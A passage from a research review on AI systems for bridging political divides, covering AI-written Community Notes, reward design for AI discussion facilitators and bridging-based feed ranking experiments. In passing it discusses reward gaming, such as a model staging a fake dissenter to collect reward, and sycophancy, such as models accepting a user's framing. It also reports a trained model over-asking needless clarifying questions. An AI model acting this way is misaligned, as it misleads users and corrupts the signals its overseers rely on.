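Li and Bakker also fitted a regression to the individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It adjusts for how lenient each rater is and lets the advantage of AI notes vary with the rater factor $f$, which is negative on the left and positive on the right:

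$$\text{AI advantage} = 0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$$

AI notes lead by about 10 points on a 100-point scale both at the centre, where $f$ is zero, and at −0.5. The lead shrinks to about one point at +0.5, and AI notes fall behind beyond roughly +0.55. A version of the regression with three groups of raters also gives a lead of about one point on the right. The simple averages show a larger lead there, probably because they count every note equally, while the regression counts individual ratings and so gives more influence to notes that many people rated.

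This matters for a bridging score because the note intercept is the height of the fitted line at zero, close to where the AI notes had their largest lead. If the score were instead the lowest group's average, the three-group estimates would put AI notes only about one point ahead. There is reasonable evidence that a prompted model can write notes that people with different politics find helpful, but much weaker evidence that it wins over right-leaning raters.

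The advantage was largest on posts about health and medicine and about conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. It was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, because checking them often requires specialised detection tools that the pipeline lacked.

X labels AI notes, and the label may have affected how raters judged them. Raters could also read several notes on one post, and a note read late may seem less useful because the reader already knows what it says. In Li and Bakker's analysis, when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71 per cent of the pairs were ties. The AI note was rated higher in 54.4 per cent of the rest, a real but modest lead.

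### Why the publication rates conflict

Although individual raters preferred the AI notes, X published only 13.07 per cent of them, compared with 18.02 per cent of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. An AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it as potentially misleading, whereas a person could write a note immediately. On posts with both types of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes stay visible for longer and get better placement, so they collect more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. The penalties in the formula lower the scores of notes with few ratings.

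To equalise exposure, Li and Bakker used scores recomputed from raters who rated every note on a post. These raters gave 13,721 ratings on 663 posts. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference, although the estimated gap between notes on the same post was only about 0.02. The difference in publication rates (2.40 against 1.89 per cent) could easily be due to chance.

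They also compared notes on the same post written within an hour of each other. X published 21.6 per cent of the AI notes and 22.8 per cent of the human ones. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the rates were 27.9 and 27.0 per cent. The second comparison is less reliable because a note's success may bring it more ratings. Together, these checks suggest that timing and exposure explain most of the AI notes' lower publication rate, but they do not show that X would publish AI notes more often under equal conditions.

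Purnell (2026) reaches a much more favourable result in *AI Writers on Community Notes*. His study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government, covers all the AI writers on the platform over seven months. X showed their notes at more than double the rate for notes written by humans.

| | Li and Bakker | Purnell |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2025 to January 2026 | September 2025 to March 2026 |
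| AI writers | 1 | 24 |
| AI notes | 1,614 | 31,464 |
| Human notes | 1,332, on the same set of posts | 392,451, on any post |
| AI notes published | 13.07% | 18.0% |
| Human notes published | 18.02% | 8.9% |
| Average ratings per AI note | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| Average ratings per human note | 109.9 | 81.3 |

The studies differ mainly in which human notes they include. Purnell's comparison includes notes on posts that AI writers could not see or did not choose to write about, including many warnings about cryptocurrency scams. About 18 per cent of his human notes said that a post was not misleading, which AI writers could not do. Li and Bakker's human notes were all on posts that users had flagged and that an AI system had judged to need a note. X published those notes at twice the rate of human notes in general, and at almost exactly the rate of the AI notes in Purnell's study. The choice of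 posts could therefore account for most or all of the advantage Purnell found for AI notes.

The publication rate also varied among AI writers, from 16.9 to 23.5 per cent for the seven that wrote the most, so Li and Bakker's writer may have been less successful than its main competitors. Purnell's study cannot show whether this is so, because it does not compare notes on the same post. Timing does not explain his result, since AI notes had fewer ratings than human notes in his data too, but still appeared more often.

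Purnell also calculates a "verdict success rate", the share of notes with a final verdict that were rated helpful. The rate is 88.8 per cent for AI notes and 68.5 per cent for human notes. He treats this as a measure of quality unaffected by lack of exposure. But only about a fifth of the AI notes and an eighth of the human notes received a verdict, and the two groups of notes still concern different posts. A note that one side likes and the other dislikes also tends to stay undecided, so it drops out of the calculation instead of counting as a failure.

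### The shortage of raters

Most notes of both types get no verdict, and more AI writers would add to the queue. Purnell estimates that 7,040 AI notes were waiting only for more ratings and that 6,193 of them would pass if people rated them. He calls this estimate conservative, but it depends on the waiting notes being as good as those that already have a verdict. Raters may have ignored many of the waiting notes because those notes seemed pointless.

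He suggests adding AI raters, trained on human ratings from across the political spectrum, to make an initial assessment of notes. X would give their ratings less weight than people's, label them and check them for bias. This could help decide which notes people see first. Using AI ratings to decide which notes to publish would be riskier, especially for notes by RLCF writers, because the AI raters and the reward model would learn from the same data and might share the same errors. A note that benefited from such an error would do well in both training and evaluation.

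Li and colleagues prefer to help human raters do more. They suggest grouping near-identical notes so that people rate only a few distinct ones. When a claim reappears in another post, they suggest adapting a note that people have already approved for it. They also suggest having one AI system attack a note and another defend it, so that the rater can judge an argument without starting the research alone.

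AI writers' share of notes is growing quickly. In Purnell's data, it rose from 0.2 per cent in September 2025 to 12.7 per cent in March 2026. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 report by the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis that eight bots were writing half of all notes, although he may have counted differently from Purnell. If AI notes come to dominate, a future reward model would learn mostly from ratings of text by a few similar systems. It would have less evidence of how people respond to the other ways of writing that the novelty reward is supposed to encourage.

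### Approval and accuracy

All these results come from people's judgements of whether a note is helpful. Purnell assumes that a rating takes about a minute and a half, which is enough time to notice a note's tone and sources but often too little to check the sources. AI notes did better on these visible qualities in Li and Bakker's comparison of notes on the same posts. Raters who approved of a note tagged AI notes as citing good sources more often (58.2 against 51.2 per cent), and critical raters tagged them as argumentative or biased less often (15.4 against 22.3 per cent).

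They found no such advantage for factual correctness. Critical raters tagged AI notes as incorrect 24.0 per cent of the time and human notes 22.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In Purnell's data, the figures were 31.9 and 31.6 per cent. AI notes received fewer "not helpful" ratings overall, so about 10 per cent of all their ratings included the "incorrect" tag, compared with about 11 per cent for human notes. These tags record raters' opinions, so partisans may tag a true note as incorrect, and raters may miss a convincing mistake.

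The cited sources provide some indirect evidence. Li and Bakker looked up the websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets for reliability. Sites cited in AI notes averaged 3.48 for factual reporting on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.21 for those in human notes. But the service covered only 58 per cent of the links in AI notes and 38 per cent of those in human notes, and a source from a reliable outlet may not support the note's claim. De and colleagues list checking for such support as future work.

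An accurate note can also fail to win approval. In Purnell's data, the most common complaint about AI notes was that the post did not need one. Li and Bakker's critical raters also made this complaint more often about AI notes than about human ones (36.6 against 25.7 per cent). Purnell describes a note that gave the correct origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. Another correctly gave a public figure's location as a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there. Low ratings for such notes are reasonable, but they measure relevance rather than accuracy.

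Professional fact-checkers could test accuracy directly by verifying a random sample of AI and human notes without knowing who wrote them. The sample would need to include unpublished notes, because published notes alone could not show whether raters had rejected true ones. This test matters more for RLCF than for a prompted writer, because RLCF's reward would come mostly from predicted ratings. If raters do not check a fact, the training does not directly reward the writer for getting it right.

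## Rewarding the way a conversation is conducted

A Community Notes rater can judge a note from its text, but a message in a conversation is harder to score because its value depends on what people say next. Suppose an AI facilitator joins the speed-limit group and, at turn two, asks which streets each member means by "built-up areas". The question looks unremarkable, but at turn ten, two members who seemed to disagree discover that they mean the same streets, and they settle on a limit for them. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "credit assignment problem" for the difficulty of working out which earlier step deserves the reward.

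The simplest ways of assigning credit to messages work badly. Rating each message as it appears will usually favour a neat summary over a useful question. Rating the whole conversation at the end and crediting every message equally gives that question no more credit than a pointless interruption. Averaging over enough conversations would reveal the difference, but conversations among people are slow and expensive to collect.

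### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tackle this problem for one person working with one assistant. To score a reply, they let the conversation continue with a second language model playing the user, and then score the whole exchange. The reward for a reply $m$ is the expected score over possible continuations:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h, m, f)\big]$$

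Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is a simulated continuation and $R$ is the score of the complete conversation. $R$ is the sum of a measure of task success and a model judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write.

Suppose an assistant can either ask what a user wants or answer at once. If it asks, three simulated conversations score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If it answers at once, they score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, because the assistant guessed the user's wishes correctly only once. The question therefore gets an average reward of 0.8 and the immediate answer 0.4, although the question itself contains no useful content.

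In one of the researchers' coding examples, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one immediately, but the function also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model asked about such choices first. A reward for immediate helpfulness scored the first reply higher because it looked more complete. A reward for task success gave both replies zero, since one was wrong and the other contained no solution yet. Only the reward based on a simulated future of the conversation scored the question clearly higher.

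Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so Wu and colleagues look only a few turns ahead and found two turns a good compromise. This solves only part of the credit problem, because a question at turn two whose benefit appears at turn ten would earn little under a short window unless the judge detected some progress earlier.

They used these rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. In simulated tests, it did 18.5 per cent better on the tasks and 46.3 per cent better on interactivity than the best alternative, which was usually the same model instructed to ask questions. These gains are relative; accuracy on maths problems, for example, rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent. The gain in interactivity is less impressive than it looks, because the reward included a model judge's rating of engagement.

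The more convincing test, with 201 people, suggests that training on simulated users helped real users. Each person wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the assistants. Those using the trained model reported 17.6 per cent higher satisfaction and spent 10.4 per cent less time than those using the untrained one. Between turns six and nine, ratings of the untrained model fell while ratings of the trained one rose. One person complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

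The training also made the model ask for clarification too often, and in a group each needless question interrupts several people. On a separate set of questions, the rate of asking rose from 16 to 53 per cent in ambiguous cases, but also from about 10 to about 28 per cent in clear ones.

Extending the method to groups would be difficult. The simulated user in these experiments has a fixed goal, such as a particular article, and the score depends on how close the result comes to it. Members of the speed-limit group have different goals, which may change as they talk. A simulator would have to imitate how they respond to each other, which seems hard because Shao's language-model agents agreed more often than the people they replaced.

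### Scoring the discussion of a simulated panel

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separately scores several aspects of a discussion that takes place inside one model. The model has to decide which of two AI-written answers is better. It writes the parts of several speakers, who give their verdicts and discuss any disagreement, and of a final judge, who decides if they cannot agree. In one training example, the question was how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take four hours, and both answers were 16 hours. One speaker preferred the clearer answer, another objected that shirts dry side by side and still need only four hours, and the panel ended with a tie.

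The model first learned to imitate about 8,500 discussions in which other models had reached the same verdict as a human. Reinforcement learning then used four rewards. One checks the format, for instance whether every speaker has given a verdict and a justification. The table shows how the other three score some typical discussions.

| What happens in the panel | Outcome | Discussion quality | Efficiency |
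|---|---|---|---|
| All agree at once and are right | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All agree at once and are wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discussion corrects a wrong majority | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Discussion changes nobody's verdict, and the right majority prevails | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Discussion overturns a right majority | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

A panel that agrees on the correct answer without debate gets the top score for discussion quality, and one that confidently agrees on a wrong answer gets zero. The efficiency score includes a penalty for talking a correct majority into an error. If a dissenter makes a case and persuades nobody, the panel gets only 0.3 for discussion quality, the same as a panel that has talked itself into a mistake. Most theorists of deliberation would value that dissenter more highly.

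All three scores in the table depend on a known right answer. Qian and colleagues describe the discussion reward as independent of the outcome, but their formula compares the panel's verdict with the correct label. Without the label, nobody could tell the first row from the second. The speed-limit group has no such label, so someone would have to decide in advance which limit was correct, and the facilitator would learn to steer the group towards that person's view. Indicators such as the Discourse Quality Index avoid this problem by scoring conduct regardless of the result.

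The scores could also encourage staged disagreement, since one model writes every speaker's lines. A panel that is unanimous and wrong gets nothing, but a wrong panel gets 0.3 for outcome if any speaker started with the right verdict, and another 0.3 for discussion if someone changed their mind. When the model is unsure of the verdict, it can therefore invent a dissenter so that it may still get some reward if the panel is wrong. The efficiency reward discourages this, and Qian and colleagues do not report that it happened.

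The system judges AI answers well. It scored 74.5 per cent on JudgeBench, a difficult test of this ability, while the best of the models it was compared with, which had five times as many parameters, scored 67.1. Removing the discussion reward lowered its score by about three percentage points on each of two other tests. The researchers also adjusted the reward weights during training. The model mastered the format within about 50 steps, so they gave more weight to rewards that were still below their targets. This raised accuracy by one to three points compared with fixed weights.

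It is less clear that the simulated speakers persuade each other for good reasons. When a speaker changed their verdict, the panel's final answer was right 91.0 per cent of the time on one test and 85.7 per cent on another. These figures are close to the model's overall accuracy on the same tests, 91.3 and 87.5 per cent, though Qian and colleagues compare them with a chance level of 50 per cent. Discussion may still have helped, because disputed cases are probably harder.

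The evidence for discussion among separate models is stronger. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into a simulated chat room and asked them to reach consensus. When the models estimated the number of discs in a jar, the squared error of their consensus (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.164, compared with 0.195 for the average of their first guesses. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from talking. The other tasks, which included reviewing papers and forecasting football matches, also had answers to check against. These results are about AI panels and do not show that a similar reward would improve a discussion among people.

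### Rewarding good arguments

A designer who has no right answers to reward could reward good arguments instead, hoping that a model that argues better will also judge better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this on moral dilemmas and concluded that the method makes models "decisive but pliable".

They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that the two duties in each, as formalised, could not both be met. This kept easy compromises from scoring well. A small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, then wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned standpoint, such as utilitarianism. The same model compared the quality of every pair of arguments in both orders, making 56 judgements for each set of eight. A preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons earned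 a higher reward, less a penalty for length.

The judge was reasonable to begin with. On human-written arguments, when it preferred the same one in both orders, it chose the one people clearly preferred 93.3 per cent of the time. It was close to chance when people were nearly evenly divided. Training nevertheless changed how the model argued more than how well it judged:

| Test | Before | After |
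|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. Of the style features the researchers tracked, words of obligation were most strongly associated with the reward. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for giving verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to reason from is the one the user supplied. In a dispute between two people, such a model could give each of them a firm verdict in their own favour.

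The experiment did not directly test rewarding consistency, because the reward did not include it. The model became more consistent as a by-product of learning to argue in a certain style. Consistency is a poor target because, as the experiment shows, it can rise while judgement stays the same or gets slightly worse. It is also easy to produce without training. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt cut the share of changed verdicts to 2.1 per cent, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of cases.

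Even the consistency was limited to one role. When the trained model judged human-written arguments, its preference changed with their order in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent before training. Because the model was its own judge, the reward may have become noisier as training went on.

The study covers one small model, with a single training run for each version, and people did not rate the trained model's arguments. The drop in accuracy on fables is small. But two variants of the training, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, also made its verdicts steadier without improving its judgement.

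### Rewriting messages for receptiveness

Other researchers want AI systems to change how people address each other. Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan (2024), in *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, study conversational receptiveness, which means showing a willingness to engage with someone's view while disagreeing with it. They drew six ways of signalling this from research in psychology, communication and linguistics:

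- hedging a claim ("perhaps", "I think");
- asking for elaboration or repeating what the other person said;
- naming shared beliefs;
- acknowledging the other person's point of view;
- agreeing with part of it;
- expressing gratitude.

The researchers took about 2,000 pairs of comments and disagreeing replies from political forums on Reddit and had GPT-4 rewrite each reply in all six ways. People rated the rewritten replies as more receptive than both the originals and versions produced by simply asking for receptiveness. The rewritten replies provoked fewer negative emotions and made readers more curious about the opposing view. The most toxic replies benefited most, although the researchers had excluded extreme cases because a rewrite would have changed their meaning too much.

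These ratings are impressions of single short replies. The raters were not in an argument, and Kambhatla and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings. Argyle and colleagues' trial is stronger evidence because its chat assistant used similar techniques (restatement, validation and politeness) in real conversations.

Receptiveness would be easy to turn into a reward, which is part of the danger. The rewritten replies often added phrases such as "thank you for", "I understand your" and "it might be". If a model added these to every message, people would probably stop taking them as signs of goodwill. A hedge can also weaken a claim the writer meant to make firmly. In the speed-limit example, if the member worried about deaths writes that lower limits would save lives, changing "would" to "might" makes the message more receptive but less faithful to what the member meant.

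Receptiveness and argument quality can also conflict. In De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment, self-judged training made the model less likely to use concessions and indirect advice, while receptive rewriting adds both. Designers who wanted to reward both qualities would have to decide how much directness to give up for politeness, and neither study shows how to make that choice.

A moderator's receptive wording may not make participants more receptive to each other. The survey *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025) describes a live experiment by Cho and colleagues in which AI facilitators used prompts based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The facilitators adapted their instructions to each user but did not make the participants more cooperative or respectful towards each other.

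### Facilitators for human groups

The effects on human groups depend on what researchers measure. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave group members different pieces of information and counted how many facts they shared. Groups with an AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups without one, a moderate to large effect. A human facilitator added only 0.4, which could be due to chance.

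Sharing more facts does not guarantee a better decision. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups chose between candidates, one of whom was the best given all the information. A facilitator that addressed the whole group brought out the most facts in that candidate's favour. Facilitating members individually brought out fewer, but nearly all of those groups chose correctly as long as at least one member had enough information to prefer the best candidate. A system rewarded for the number of facts shared would learn to address the whole group, even where individual facilitation served the group better.

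Participants' approval is another possible reward, but it may not reflect how a conversation was conducted. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues had groups of three discuss for five minutes how to divide a real donation among charities. Neither of two kinds of prompted facilitator raised agreement significantly, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many praised it for including everyone, but turns were about as unequal as in groups without one, and people sent slightly fewer messages (14 per round instead of 15).

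In a separate comparison of three models, Claude 4.5 Haiku spoke least and people in its groups sent the most messages, but participants liked it least. Training on approval could therefore favour a facilitator that talks more and leaves people less room. Approval ratings could also fail to reflect changes in what groups decide. Groups with one type of facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget than groups without a facilitator did. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them in their summaries. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

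Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, went beyond prompting and built a facilitator that learns from human conversations. They kept the model's weights fixed and had it develop a written rulebook. They started with 432 conversations among groups of three, guided by facilitators with prompts that the researchers had written for each task. One model drew lessons from the transcripts, the participants' feedback and the results, and another turned the lessons into rules. At selected moments, a judge then compared what the facilitator would do under the new rulebook and under the previous one, without being told which was which. The system used the judge's explanation of its choice to mark each rule involved as helpful, harmful or neutral.

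The final rulebook had 53 rules, many about when to keep quiet. The facilitator stays silent during rapid exchanges and after one participant has asked another a question. When it speaks, it tends to ask one person one question. The judge preferred the facilitator's decisions to those made with the handwritten prompts 61.4 per cent of the time.

Liu and colleagues then tested it in 462 conversations with 154 new groups. Participants reported less friction and anger than the earlier groups had (1.42 against 1.60 on a five-point scale) and slightly more comfort in speaking (4.69 against 4.63). They felt no more productive. They felt slightly more heard, but that difference could be due to chance. The facilitator took about a quarter fewer turns.

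The drop in friction is encouraging, but the researchers did not assign groups to the two facilitators at random. The second set of participants also began with lower expectations of AI facilitation, and neither study had groups without a facilitator. A facilitator that simply spoke less might have done as well.

Liu and colleagues also claim that the learned facilitator preserved task outcomes, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The share of groups that agreed on a valid division of money in a negotiation fell from 84.6 to 76.8 per cent, and the share that agreed unanimously on a charity fell from 88.2 to 83.8 per cent. Neither drop is statistically significant, but with only about 150 groups in each condition, the negotiation result is consistent with both no change and a fall of more than 15 points.

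This system also has the credit problem. The judge compares two actions at a single moment and cannot account for their later effects. Silence may look best at each individual turn, but a facilitator that hardly ever speaks may seem useless by the end. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Wu and colleagues' remedy would be to simulate the group's next few turns, but Liu and colleagues doubt that language models imitate human groups well enough. A slower alternative is to withhold some of the facilitator's questions at random in real groups, as Gelauff and colleagues did with their nudges, and compare how the conversations end.

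## Ranking feeds and comments by bridging measures

An AI facilitator adds messages to a conversation, whereas a ranking system mostly decides which existing messages people see first. On a large platform, it collects candidate posts for each user, predicts how likely that user is to click on, like, share or reply to each one, and sorts the posts by a weighted sum of the predictions. A designer who wants the feed to bridge divides can add another term to the sum. If $E$ is a post's predicted engagement and $B$ is its bridging score, both between 0 and 1, a simple version is

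$$S = (1 - w)E + wB$$

where $w$ is the weight on bridging.

Suppose two posts about speed limits compete for the top of a feed. One accuses everyone who opposes 20 mph limits of not caring whether children die. Its predicted engagement is 0.9 and its bridging score is 0.2. In the other, a van driver describes his delivery round past a school and asks what a lower limit would change. Its predicted engagement is 0.5 and its bridging score is 0.7. If the ranking gives bridging a weight of 0.3 and engagement the remaining 0.7, the accusation comes first, by 0.69 to 0.56. The van driver's post comes first once the bridging weight exceeds about 0.44, and at 0.6 it leads by 0.62 to 0.48.

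The effect of a weight also depends on how widely the scores are spread. If the scoring model rarely used the ends of its scale and gave bridging scores of 0.4 and 0.5, the van driver would come first only at weights above 0.8.

Researchers outside the platforms cannot set this weight, because they do not control the engagement predictions. Most use a browser extension that intercepts the feed, sends the posts to the researchers' server and displays them in order of the researchers' score. The platform has already picked those posts, largely for engagement, so this is like choosing the posts with $w = 0$ and sorting them with $w = 1$.

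### Where the bridging score comes from

Community Notes and Polis use approval from opposing groups, but a new post has no ratings yet. A model can predict them instead. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. In one, GPT-4o-mini predicted, on a scale of 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average Democrat and the average Republican would find each post. A post counted as bridging if both ratings were at least 3, and its score was the lower of the two. The researchers did not systematically validate these ratings.

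The alternative is a text classifier, a model that scores the wording of a post for some quality. The best-known classifiers for this purpose come from Jigsaw, a Google unit whose Perspective API has long scored comments for toxicity. In 2024, Jigsaw added experimental "bridging attributes", including reasoning, curiosity, compassion and respect. It built them by fine-tuning a language model on people's ratings of about 12,000 online comments.

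Two of the five rankers used these classifiers. One sorted posts and comments by the average of six positive attributes: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other subtracted penalties for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.

A classifier can score well in tests and still measure the wrong thing. Jigsaw's classifier for nuance scored 0.88 in tests where guessing would score 0.5, slightly higher than its classifiers for reasoning and curiosity. Stray and colleagues still removed it because it mostly responded to comment length. They also removed the classifier for profanity, among others, because it flagged too many constructive comments.

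Perspective was still running in October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no help with moving to another. The closure will make these two rankers hard to reproduce exactly. General-purpose language models can do similar work, and other researchers already use them.

### Tests on prepared feeds and comments

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, showed how to build such a score from social science. They started with a political science survey measure of anti-democratic attitudes, which has eight parts, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. They turned it into instructions for human coders and then into prompts for GPT-4, which rated how strongly a post promoted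 each attitude. The model's ratings correlated with the human coders' ratings at 0.75.

In an online experiment, 1,380 American partisans saw one of several versions of a prepared political feed, or no feed. When people rated the posts, moving high-scoring ones down reduced participants' hostility to the other party by 0.25 standard deviations compared with an engagement-based feed, and removing and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. In a second experiment with 558 people, moving posts down using GPT-4's ratings also reduced hostility by 0.25. The ranker scored what posts expressed, while the researchers measured how participants felt, so the ranking did not guarantee the result. However, the result shows only the immediate effect of one artificial feed.

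*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) tested early versions of Jigsaw's classifiers on news comments. In the study, 460 American news readers saw mock comment sections for two New York Times articles, a political opinion piece and a restaurant guide. Each section had ten comments, either in the newspaper's own order or chosen by a classifier for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. Participants spent a minute or two on each section and then rated it.

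For the political article, selecting for curiosity or constructiveness made the comments seem about half a standard deviation more trustworthy. Readers also found them more interesting and expected less hostility towards newcomers, but were no more likely to say they would return. Selecting for personal stories made no significant difference for this article, although it made the restaurant comments more informative. The study measured readers' opinions of the comment section, including how favourable the commenters seemed towards each party, but not readers' own feelings about the parties.

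Many readers disliked how long the constructive comments were, and one found them "a little exhausting to read". Length may therefore have affected the rankings before Stray and colleagues found the same problem in the nuance classifier.

### Evidence from real feeds

One reason to change real feeds is evidence that engagement ranking promotes divisive posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The engagement ranking showed people more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other side, and users reported that these posts made them feel worse. Users also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected.

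This audit measured the content of feeds and people's reactions to it, not whether the ranking made anyone more hostile in the long run. It also explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and hostile content but may have reinforced echo chambers, so ranking by users' stated preferences instead of their clicks does not necessarily favour posts that appeal across divided groups.

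Removing the engagement ranking doesn't seem to be enough to reduce polarisation either. Stray and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which researchers working with Meta restored chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or demoted like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result, obtained by targeting hostile content directly. The study, published in Science in 2025, applied Jia and colleagues' eight-part score to the real feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. These posts made up about 11 per cent of the average feed. After three days without changes, the extension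 altered some participants' feeds for seven days. In one experiment it moved flagged posts down, and in the other it inserted extra ones at random positions.

Moving the posts down cut participants' exposure to them by 91 per cent. The day after the experiment, these participants rated the other party 2.11 points warmer on a 100-point scale than a control group did (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 4.06). Participants who saw extra flagged posts rated it 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers did not measure whether the change lasted. People were also about five points less angry while using the reduced feed, but this effect was gone by the final survey. The researchers found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X.

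Users were randomly assigned, and reducing and increasing their exposure to hostile posts had opposite effects, which is good evidence that these posts affect how people feel about the other party. The size of the effect is much less certain, since both intervals nearly reach zero. It is also puzzling that the effects were similar in size, given that the extension moved down an average of 85 posts per user per day in one experiment and inserted only 11 in the other.

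### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran a longer and broader test. They chose three ranking algorithms from a competition they held and added the two based on Jigsaw's classifiers. They then randomly assigned 9,386 people in the United States to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' usual feeds. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election, and participants had used their new feeds for roughly three to four months by the final survey.

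The main outcome was an index of hostility between the parties, which combined feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The table gives each ranker's effect on this index, on an index of users' experiences and on desktop use. The first two columns of results are in standard deviations and the last two in minutes a day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

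| Ranker | Change to the feed | Hostility | Experience | Facebook use | X use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Sorts by positive attributes | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also penalises negative attributes | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ideologically surprising ones | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† |
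| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† |
| Add News | Inserts posts from reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 |

Across all five rankers, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.003 to 0.05. This is roughly a ninth of the effect that Jia and colleagues found with a prepared feed, although the measures differ. The researchers found no significant change in empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news, but general trust in other people rose slightly.

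All five estimates for hostility point in the same direction, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that many kinds of intervention might work. But they compared every ranker with the same control group, so an unusual result in that group would have shifted all five estimates in the same direction.

They also report that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. This change was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Participants seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by about the same amount, though neither change was significant on its own. A system could therefore improve on this measure partly by making people think less of their own party, which few people would call bridging. Piccardi and colleagues' figure of 2.11 points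 covers only warmth towards the other party, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Diverse Approval is closest to a bridging score in the strict sense, but it had the smallest estimated effect on hostility. Its interval runs from a reduction of about 0.05 to an increase of about 0.02, so it may have worked as well as the others or not at all. Add News, which has no bridging score, had the largest estimated effect. The evidence for ranking by approval across divides therefore comes mostly from other sources, such as the Community Notes surveys.

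The effect on platform use is less clear than the announcement's title, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests. Stray and colleagues report an average increase of 0.32 minutes a day on X across all the rankers. But the five separate estimates average only 0.13, and the two Jigsaw-based rankers probably dominate the reported average, since their combined figure is almost identical to it. Users of the ranker that also penalised negative attributes became less hostile and their total time on the three platforms barely changed, as the title suggests, but Diverse Approval cut use of X by about a sixth.

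Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because their extension did not work on phones and less hostile users might share fewer hostile posts with others. Politicians and journalists might also change what they write to reach more people. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because most people who wrote the posts had no reason to know the ranking had changed.

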